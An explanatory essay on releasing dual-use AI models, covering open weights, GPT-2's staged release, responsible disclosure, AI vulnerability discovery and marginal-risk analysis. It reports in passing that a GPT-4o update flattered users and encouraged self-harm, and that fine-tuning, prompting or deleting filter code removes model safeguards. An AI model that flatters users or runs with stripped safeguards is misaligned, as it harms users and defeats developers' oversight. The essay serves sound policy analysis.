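# Releasing dual-use AI models: when companies should publish them and what they should say about misuse

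## Dual-use models, the ways of releasing them, and the two questions

A tool or finding is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, as most general-purpose AI models can. Solaiman (2023) pointed out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that a language model that corrects grammar and translates can also write phishing messages and spam. A company that has trained such a model must decide whether to give outsiders access to it, and in what form. It must also decide what to tell the public about how people could misuse the model, including what it tested, how, and what it found. Public debate often treats these two decisions as one. Much of that debate concerns Meta (formerly Facebook), which has published the files of many of its models for anyone to download and change.

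### One ability, two uses

Finding software flaws is one example of a dual-use ability. Every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider crash a machine or take it over. People who want to repair the program and people who want to break in must first find these mistakes, so a model that is good at finding them helps both.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, and the maintainers have since fixed it. Anthropic had not trained the model for this work. The skill came with better reasoning about code, so a developer cannot easily remove the ability to attack software and keep the ability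 to repair it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the question of how far filtering the training data can limit offensive hacking without also damaging defensive skill.

The user doesn't need to be an expert either. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) described how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a real flaw in six hours, in an add-on that more than 40,000 websites use. The reporter disclosed the flaw, but someone else might not have.

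Which use prevails depends partly on who has the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of large US firms for defensive work and kept it from the general public. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that the firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. This share fell because the firms disclosed more flaws while the number exploited stayed roughly the same, so the safer reading is that attackers gained nothing measurable from the extra disclosures. Mosk could not observe whether users installed the fixes, and Anthropic had picked the firms itself. More importantly, attackers did not have the model, so the result provides evidence about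 restricted access but little about what would have happened if anyone could have downloaded Mythos Preview.

### What weights are, and the range of release options

Downloading a model means downloading its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model performs well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that releases the weights spares others that cost. Running the model costs far less and requires only the weights, suitable hardware, and a program that applies the weights to inputs, which a competent developer can write.

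A developer has many other options for releasing a model. Solaiman, a researcher at the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, studied generative systems made public between 2018 and 2022 and arranged the ways of releasing them on a gradient of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based (through an API, which lets other programs use the model), downloadable, and fully open. Five of these levels differ in what the developer can still see, change and withdraw.

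| Level | What outsiders get | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | All use, which is internal | Everything | No outside access exists |
| Hosted | A website or app | Requests and answers on its own servers | The model and its filters, at any time | One user's access, or the whole service |
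| API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with further training | Accounts, activity, and data that users send for training | The same, plus limits on volume | The same |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Download counts, little about use | Future versions only | Its own download page, not existing copies |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | The same | The same | The same, and outsiders have what they need to rebuild the model |

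Staged release, the remaining level, is better understood as a schedule in which the developer starts with a smaller or more restricted version and widens access as it learns more, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. This only works while the developer controls the weights. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked after 12 days of hosting.

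A developer can also restrict who gets access, at almost any level. Several did so in the autumn of 2026 with models strong in cybersecurity. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Google began with vetted defenders (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*). Anthropic set up three tiers of access, with looser blocking for security professionals who qualify. These tiers are practical because the filters run on the company's own servers. Restricting who can download a model is much less effective, because one approved person can pass the file on. In 2023 Meta gave researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model case by case, and the weights were on the open internet a week later (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *Open-Sourcing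 Highly Capable Foundation Models*).

How many people can use a model depends on more than its place on the gradient. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) separate release, which makes a component available, from access, which also takes hardware, money and skill. They estimate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own equipment took at least eight data-centre chips, costing about $200,000 before servers. That expense is an obstacle, but it shrinks as hardware improves, and the released file remains available. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026 with about twice as many parameters, runs on two desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). A developer who relies on cost to prevent misuse will therefore have less protection later, when it can no longer reverse the release.

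### Why downloadable weights are a special case

The biggest difference along the gradient is between API access and downloadable weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have forced them to, and anyone who liked the fault would have had reason to keep the old file. Hosting platforms can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual misusers, but determined ones can find a copy elsewhere.

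The developer also cannot see how people use a model that runs on their own computers. With a hosted service, it can check who its customers are, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Without usage data, enforcement is harder, and so is research into how much harm or good a release has done.

Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and whoever runs the model can leave them out. Seger and colleagues report that deleting a single line of code disabled Stable Diffusion's filter. Other safeguards are refusals that the developer trained into the weights, and further training can undo them. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They expect that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal laborious. Clever prompting gets past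 the refusals of hosted models too, but their developers can respond once they notice.

The benefits of open weights, like the risks, come largely from the owner's loss of control. A hospital can run a downloaded model without sending patient records to another company. Researchers can study the internals of a near-frontier model without asking permission, as they did with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and developers can adapt a model to a minority language that no large company serves. Much of this would be lost if the owner could watch every user and recall every copy.

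### Open weight, open source, and a published paper

Companies often call such models "open source", usually inaccurately. The Open Source Initiative maintains the definition of that term, which dates from 1998 and sets ten criteria for a licence, including access to the source code and no discrimination between users or fields of use. Meta described Llama 2 as open source, but its licence excluded commercial use by firms with more than 700 million monthly users and forbade training other language models on its outputs. The Initiative objected. Most developers also withhold their training data and training code. "Open-weight" means only that anyone may download the weights.

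The label has legal consequences because the EU's AI Act exempts genuinely open-source models from some documentation duties. However, as Constantin (2026) explained in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, the exemption does not cover models that the law classes as carrying systemic risk. The licence matters much less for misuse, since its terms will not deter a person planning a serious crime.

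Publishing a model also differs from publishing a paper about it. A reader of the paper still needs the data, computing power and skill to build the model, whereas someone who has the weights can use it at once without understanding how it was made. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe argued that whether published research helps attackers or defenders more depends on the field, for instance on whether adequate defences are possible and whether others would soon discover the same thing. In *Structured access* (2022), Shevlane argued that debate had focused too much on which information to share and which to conceal, and that the central question for a trained model was how to arrange people's access to it. Shevlane added that controlled access should not mean secrecy, and that researchers should look for ways to make controlled systems transparent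 enough for others to hold their developers to account.

### Release and disclosure are separate decisions

Shevlane's caveat already contains the distinction between whether to release a model, which is about who can use it, and what to say about its abuse, which is about what people know. A company can release or withhold a model and, in either case, choose whether to discuss how it could be abused.

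OpenAI released gpt-oss and reported that versions adversarially fine-tuned to bring out the worst the model could do did not reach OpenAI's thresholds for high capability. Anthropic reported on the capabilities of a model it had not released. Its *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five chains of attack on widely used software, all found with this internal research model.

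Models released without a misuse statement are easiest to find outside the large companies, among modified models whose safeguards have been removed. Anyone can share such a model without testing it. Its description may advertise that it no longer refuses requests, but that is not a misuse assessment. Models that a company withholds without saying anything about misuse are the hardest to illustrate because, at the far end of Solaiman's gradient, only a select group inside the company knows that the system exists. Meta's Muse Wonder is a partial example. Meta kept this stronger model proprietary and, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, had published no performance data on it by late October 2026. Performance data are not a misuse assessment, but outsiders have little basis for making one without them.

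The two decisions affect each other through timing. A warning about a hosted model can still lead the company to restrict or suspend access to it. After the weights are released, a warning can help people defend themselves, but the company cannot take the model back from those who already have it.

### Why a company's position differs from a university's

Many AI researchers come from universities, where open publication is a strong norm, and they brought that norm into industry, where commercial interests can also affect the decision to publish. A company can profit from openness because outsiders improve the model for free, the company builds the improvements into its products, and being called "open" helps its reputation. It can also profit from keeping a model closed and selling access. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, cited security and performance as reasons why Meta generally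 does not open its most advanced technology. He may well be sincere, but the cautious choice also protects a valuable product, and an outsider cannot tell which consideration decided the matter.

Company and university releases also differ in scale. Muse Spark Open was available on its first day from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and seven other companies offered to run it for customers. Few university releases start with such wide distribution, so their mistakes spread more slowly.

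The company also holds most of the evidence. Before release, only its staff and the people they invite can test the model, and they choose which results to publish. Mosk could study Mythos Preview from outside because software flaws are publicly recorded in dated, numbered entries. Other kinds of abuse leave no comparable record. Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of people using AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or severe these abuses are.

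## Staged release and the comparison with computer security

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld most of it. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. It was trained to predict the next word in the text of eight million web pages, and it could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs, which earlier models could rarely do. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the abuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published a paper, code for generating text, and a version less than a tenth of the full size. It did not release the full weights, the training data or the training code.

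OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure is a computer security term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI's use of the term contributed to a debate about whether a model is enough like a software flaw for the same procedure to work.

### GPT-2 in four stages

Shevlane, in *Artefacts of Intelligence*, reconstructed the decision from interviews with OpenAI staff. In late 2018, some employees who tried GPT-2 grew uneasy at how well it wrote false stories about politicians and celebrities. They were not confident that it was dangerous, but they also wanted to start changing publication habits before much stronger models arrived. They had seen a Google post that called generating long, realistic articles an exciting application, and they wanted to frame the discussion before Google did. It would therefore be unfair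 to judge the experiment only by whether GPT-2 turned out to be harmful, since it was partly meant as practice for releasing stronger models.

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it announced the plan to publish larger and larger versions.

| 2019 | Parameters in the published version | What OpenAI published or did alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The paper and code for generating text |
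| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection; access to the larger versions for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | A report on the experience so far, and a template contract for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text, and a model card |

(OpenAI's early posts gave the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

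At each stage, OpenAI tried to judge whether releasing the next larger model would add much risk. In May it considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each version, how much human help that took, how soon others would build something similar, and how people were using the version already released.

### What the partners measured

Four outside research groups studied the larger versions of GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles written by the model. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found these articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the samples, to imitate how a real disinformation team would work. By November the Cornell researchers had credibility scores out of 10 for three sizes: 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and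 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model.

Staged release should work this way, with a measurement informing a decision. But by the same scores, the larger jump in credibility came with the August release. OpenAI published that 774-million-parameter version in the same post where it said that results like Cornell's made it more cautious.

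The other findings were less reassuring. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four extremist ideologies and showed that it could generate propaganda for them. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. The gap matters because most text is genuine. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of human writing, a website with a million human-written posts a day will flag 50,000 of them.

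In November, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because OpenAI could not monitor how people used downloaded copies, its own research had found the output hard to recognise, and it admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. The finding is evidence against any prediction that the smaller versions would quickly flood the internet with fake news, but it is very little evidence about the full model, which OpenAI was only then releasing.

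### What other groups did with their copies

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Staged release could delay misuse only if those groups also held back their models.

A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model, Grover, to write fake news so that it could study how to detect it. In May the team published the smaller versions and all the training code but withheld the largest version from the general public. Researchers could get it by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that vetting meant searching for the applicant's name on Google. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers reported sharing the model with more than 30 research teams, and conceded that his team had made up its rules alone and that another group might choose different ones. The team published the largest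 version in September, two months before OpenAI published its own.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced a copy of the full-size model and planned to publish it on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. The work had taken about 200 hours, plus cloud computing worth roughly $43,000 that Google provided free. OpenAI staff called and explained the possible abuses in more detail than their post had, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of very advanced AI, then granted that releasing this model would do little direct harm, but said it was important to set a norm of caution before far more powerful systems arrived. Leahy agreed and explained his change of mind in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, where he also asked researchers not to ridicule anyone who delays a release.

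Leahy's copy turned out to be weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had published, so withholding it didn't directly protect anyone. The episode shows that a conversation can persuade someone to withhold a model. But a policy that requires OpenAI to persuade every capable student in the world will fail as soon as one of them disagrees.

That happened in August, when two graduate students at Brown University published a full-size copy whose test results mostly fell between those of OpenAI's two largest versions. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being difficult to replicate. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could replicate the model for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that gave users more control over the subject and style of the text.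 Critics of OpenAI had said that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be very useful for abuse, and CTRL reduced that difficulty.

All of these projects ran on Google's cloud service. Gokaslan said Google provided free computing because it wanted research papers that showed off its chips. The price of computing was therefore a lower barrier than it looked.

Companies cooperated more than universities did. Hugging Face and the Israeli firm AI21 Labs held back their larger models to match OpenAI's schedule, and the chip maker NVIDIA trained a model five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code without the weights. Shevlane attributes this partly to companies' structure, since they review papers before publication, employ policy staff and can tell a researcher no. Fear of bad publicity also contributed.

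Shevlane estimates that about four to seven months passed before a malicious user could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. By 2024, anyone could train a comparable model from scratch for around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). Withholding a model this cheap to copy delays malicious users by months at best, so the value of the delay depends on what defenders can do in that time.

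### Hype and closed science

Many AI researchers disliked the decision. Some thought OpenAI was exaggerating an ordinary advance to get attention. On a standard test of predicting words from Wikipedia, GPT-2 scored 17.5 where the previous record was 18.3 (lower is better), and one researcher joked that the difference of 0.8 was what made it dangerous. The gain on that test was small, but OpenAI was worried about the model's ability to write long, coherent text, where the improvement was much easier to see. As Shevlane notes, the same new ability often earns scientific credit and creates risk, so a laboratory can hardly warn about its own work without appearing to boast.

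Other researchers objected that OpenAI had shut them out. Journalists had tried the full model before most scientists could, and researchers outside the four partner groups had to wait for the public releases. Zellers thought this was harmful, because people building defences needed to test them on the strongest model. This is the more serious complaint, because OpenAI had justified the delay as giving people time to study the models and prepare.

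If someone other than the developer chose who gets early access to a model, outside testers would have less reason to fear losing that access over an unflattering result. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to make this choice.

### How responsible disclosure works, and where the comparison fails

In computer security, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, which gives the maker time to write a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. The finder then publishes the details so that users know to update and other programmers can learn from the mistake. Patches often take only weeks. Gokaslan criticised OpenAI's much longer delay by pointing out that this secrecy often lasts about a month.

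GPT-2 fits this procedure badly from the start, because a software flaw has an owner who can be notified and the public's willingness to believe what it reads does not. OpenAI told everyone about the danger at once in a blog post, and it shared the full model with four academic groups, none of which ran a social network or an email service.

There was also no patch. *Why we release our security research*, by the security software company Elastic, describes fake text, images and audio as attacks on human perception, which no software update can repair. The nearest substitutes were detectors that made too many mistakes and advice to be more sceptical. A software update can reach millions of machines automatically, but people have to learn scepticism one by one, and it makes them doubt true reports too.

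Staged release also differs from security disclosure in the last step, publication. Publishing a software flaw does users little harm once they have installed a patch, but GPT-2's weights were about as useful to a spammer in November as they would have been in February.

Even some ordinary security flaws don't fit the procedure well. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to replace the lock system in each building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe use the dispute to show how each profession's habits reflect assumptions about how easily people can fix flaws.

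### Weighing a publication factor by factor

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework replaces the computer security comparison with a list of conditions that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. It covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the wider benefits of open science, so a finding that a publication would help attackers more is not by itself a reason to withhold it.

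A publication helps attackers less if they would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from other attackers. Researchers often add that another laboratory would soon have published it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as an excuse because every laboratory can say the same. They suggest asking what decision one would want the whole field to make.

Attackers must also be able to use what they learn. That depends on whether they read and understand research, how much else they need besides the publication, and whether they can use defensive knowledge for attacks, for example by practising evasion against a published detector. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into it depends on what the researcher publishes. A scientific insight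 helps strong groups that had come close to finding it themselves, code helps less skilled ones, and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

The same conditions apply to defenders, along with three more: how many people will start working on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. The scale of the possible harm then magnifies the result in either direction. The table applies these conditions to a software flaw and to machine-written disinformation.

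| Condition | A flaw in widely used software | Machine-written disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific results | Some governments probably would; smaller groups are less likely to |
| Can attackers use it? | Easily, if working attack code is public | Easily with the weights; from a paper alone they also need data, computing power and skill |
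| Would defenders get it anyway? | Not reliably, because a program can hide many flaws | Often, because large platforms employ AI researchers and the danger is fairly obvious |
| Who works on a solution? | The maintainers, who know the code | Platforms, researchers and newsrooms, with nobody in charge |
| Does a solution exist? | Usually a patch that removes the flaw | Only in part; detectors make mistakes, and attackers can train against them |
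| How does it spread? | By automatic update, or at once on a website | Slowly, through changes in what people trust |

The decisive difference, shown in the lower half of the table, is that publishing a software flaw leads to a repair that fixes it, while the work prompted by publishing a text generator may never solve the problem. Shevlane and Dafoe expect many AI abuses to resemble the second column because AI imitates people and so exploits ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting the habit of recognising people by voice, which nobody would want to abolish. They tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases.

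### Objections

Researchers who published models like GPT-2 had already argued for treating them like software flaws. Zellers wrote in The Gradient that the Grover model was itself the best defence because it recognised its own articles with 92% to 97% accuracy, and that other researchers needed the weights to improve on this. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that the Grover team also found a way around the detector. When the team discarded every article the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the team then trained the detector on many of them. Releasing the weights therefore helps defenders, but attackers and defenders can keep adapting to each other.

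Zellers also argued that a serious adversary would train a bigger model, since the largest Grover cost only $35,000 to train. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider all potential wrongdoers, most of whom have less money and skill than a state. Both points are valid, and their relative importance depends on the cost of training. Withholding the weights of a GPT-2-class model would be pointless if training one costs $20. Shevlane and Dafoe's reply is much stronger for today's leading models, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

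Anyone who accepts Shevlane and Dafoe's contrast and still favours staged release must explain what a nine-month delay achieves if society cannot change its habits in that time. For GPT-2, the best answer is that the delay gave OpenAI time to gather information. OpenAI could have stopped at 774 million parameters if its partners had found something alarming or if misuse had appeared. This justifies staged release as a way to learn about a model, but not as a way to give the public time to adapt to it.

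The contrast also depends on what a model can do. Shevlane and Dafoe, writing in 2020 when text and voice imitation dominated the debate, expected the balance to vary within AI. A model that finds software flaws belongs in the first column of the table, since most of the flaws it finds are in maintained software and could be patched.

### Mythos Preview and the repair backlog

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is such a model. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which selected companies use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software, while Anthropic uses it to search open-source programs for flaws. Anthropic could choose recipients who had software to fix, an option OpenAI did not have when it released GPT-2 in stages in 2019.

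Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the open-source work, which covers Mythos Preview and other Claude models. The models flag possible flaws, and outside security firms then try to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is and write a report for the program's maintainers. Anthropic also sends some findings straight to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them. It keeps the details secret until a disclosure period ends, but in the meantime it publishes a hash of each finding, a kind of digital fingerprint. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic has not altered them.

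By 2 November 2026 the models had found 37,966 possible flaws. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about a sixth, and confirmed 94% of those as real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, about one in eight of those reported.

Most findings are waiting for a person to check them, and most reported flaws are waiting for a person to fix them. Even if all 629 patches came in the seven months after the April launch, that is about 90 a month. At that pace, fixing the other 4,458 reported flaws would take roughly four years, not counting new ones.

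This estimate is rough and may be too pessimistic. Patches lag behind reports, 3,225 of the reports had no outside check and may include false alarms, and maintainers will leave some harmless flaws alone. Anthropic also considers severity and the maintainers' workload when it sends reports, so the worst flaws may be getting attention first. But a patch protects only the users who install it, and Anthropic's count does not show how many have.

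Large companies seem to be coping better. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These firms have paid staff and established ways of sending out updates, and they will need both to handle the number of flaws being found. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported that Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month.

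Outsiders have had trouble checking the progress. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but complained that maintainers had patched almost none of them and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of giving details. In June the security firm VulnCheck noted that Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories while its dashboard had shown 27 fixed flaws for almost three weeks. After five months VulnCheck still could not reconcile the published figures, although it did not doubt that AI finds real flaws. The fingerprints will eventually help outsiders check the findings, but only those whose details Anthropic has released.

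A head start helps only with flaws that somebody repairs before attackers can find them, so the size of the backlog matters less than whether it can be cleared within Anthropic's lead. Schneier disputes that lead, denying that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than other models, while Anthropic points out that the model came first in two academic tests of building attacks. By the autumn, OpenAI and Google had strong cybersecurity models too, and a reporter with no coding experience had found a real flaw using free models. A lead of some months is enough for a company that can patch in weeks, but not for an open-source project with years of repairs waiting. Reporting more flaws to such a project will not make it much safer until somebody has time to fix them.

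## How much danger one more release adds

A company publishing the weights of a model that finds software flaws can argue that attackers will gain little because they already have similar tools. This is a claim about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, software and information make possible. Two people who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about its marginal risk if they compare the model with different things.

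### What marginal risk measures

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, studied open-weight models as a group. They defined marginal risk as the extent to which these models increase the risk to society from deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. For a single release, this is a subtraction:

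marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

The danger a release adds is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it, which is the baseline. Expected harm is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, summed over all of them. To estimate the baseline, someone has to decide what the world without the release contains. It might contain only search engines and textbooks, or also every model that people can already download.

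The danger a release adds is usually easier to estimate than the model's total risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that catastrophes are rare and poorly documented, which makes the total hard to quantify, but that comparing two models is often feasible. The estimate should be an absolute amount rather than a percentage of the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the example that a 5% increase in heart attack deaths would kill vastly more people than a 5% increase in shark attack deaths.

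### The six steps, applied to fake intimate images

Kapoor and colleagues assess a type of misuse in six steps. One of their two worked examples is fake intimate images, where someone alters a picture of a real person without consent.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here the culprits are mostly individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, who make sexual images of people they know or of public figures.
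2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models. People have long used Photoshop for this, and later face-swapping programs. One Telegram bot of that older kind produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences. The older software runs on ordinary computers and has spread too widely to suppress, so the defences act mainly on distribution. Social media platforms can remove images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms.
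4. Look for evidence of what open-weight models add. Users can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once someone shares the fine-tuned version, people with no expertise can use it. Closed image generators can block such requests, but users of open ones easily get around the blocks. By early 2024 there were several known incidents with real victims.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition. Many image models run on a phone or a laptop, so containing the models is generally not feasible. Platforms and police can still act against versions tuned for this purpose and against the images, although anonymous and encrypted channels may limit what new laws achieve.
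6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Safeguards on future models will not affect the models people already have, and moderation on large platforms leaves smaller ones untouched.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image models add considerable risk and that defending against it looks hard. They were comparing against a world with no open-weight models. A company deciding today whether to publish one more image generator needs a different baseline, because the older generators will stay in circulation either way. The same evidence can therefore support the claims that open image models have done considerable harm and that the next one will add little.

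In their other worked case, finding software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk as low. Attackers had used automatic flaw-finding tools for years, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models to find flaws. But the rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Those assumptions were reasonable in February 2024, but Anthropic's models have since found flaws far faster than maintainers can fix them, so the rating is weak evidence about a model published now.

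The steps also show how thin the research was. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different threat, and found six of them incomplete. They noted that this doesn't make the studies wrong. But an incomplete study cannot, on its own, establish either that open models add risk or that the added risk is small.

### The argument for release

Even a complete assessment doesn't settle whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no way of trading risks against benefits, leaves out the cost of not releasing a model, and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. A company that wants to justify publication needs a longer argument, which in its simplest form has three premises:

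1. The harmful ability is already available elsewhere.
2. This release therefore adds little to what attackers can do.
3. The benefits of open weights are large.

For models released after others, there is quite good evidence that the harmful abilities are already available. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, did about as well, so anyone who wanted that level of help could already download it.

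However, attackers may not use every model available to them. Williams and colleagues examined a closely related argument, that a company may weaken its safeguards when a rival's equally capable model has weaker ones. They found that total misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They considered the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. A terrorist might choose a famous model over an obscure one that would help more, which matters for a company as well known as Meta.

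The ability also has to be available in the same form. If the only comparable model is a hosted one whose owner can close accounts, a downloadable copy gives an attacker something new. The first company to publish weights at a given level of ability therefore cannot argue that the ability is already available in that form. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) takes this into account by recommending the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, when an open release would exceed the best closed models, and only light measures when it falls well below them.

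The premise that a release adds little danger has some support, since attackers often lack things that no model can supply. A person who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information, so supplying more information changes little if it was never the main obstacle. Kapoor and colleagues also cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the relevant information compared with the internet.

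That evidence is now old, and it came from much weaker models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This doesn't show that the models could give such help, but these companies can no longer say with confidence that their models add little danger.

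Assessments can also easily test the wrong people. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to those of the model's developer. An ordinary user may be unable to remove a model's safeguards, but a professional team can remove them and publish the result for everyone else. An assessment that gives novices the original model will therefore underestimate what they can do a few weeks later.

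The benefits of open weights are the best-established part of the argument. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire their closed models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment that used them. Some research, such as a study that simulated online behavior, including abuse, also requires a model without filters. Open weights let people other than the developer decide what a model should and shouldn't say. They also help small firms compete. The computing to train Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and a firm that downloads them avoids that expense.

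Each benefit has limits. Outsiders cannot tell from the weights alone what data a model was trained on, and releasing the weights allows outside scrutiny but does not ensure that anyone does it. More competition among companies that build on models does little to reduce the dominance of the few firms that supply chips and computing power.

The benefits of a release, like its risks, depend on what it adds to the models already available. If attackers gain little from a new model because they can already download an equally good one, researchers and small companies gain little for the same reason. This argument for release works best when a model is better at something useful and no better at anything dangerous, such as one that handles more languages or runs on cheaper hardware. It is weak when the model's main attraction is that it is more capable at everything.

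### The argument from concentration of power

Meta sees the spread of power as the most important benefit of open weights. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made this case in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay dated 10 August 2026. Meta announced alongside the essay that it was publishing the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had an AI that was superhuman at cybersecurity, that person could break into almost any system. If everyone had one, he says, people would use it to strengthen every system, and the world would be more secure than it is now. He points out that Hugging Face relied on widely available open models to patch flaws during a security incident. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, because nothing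 could then check them.

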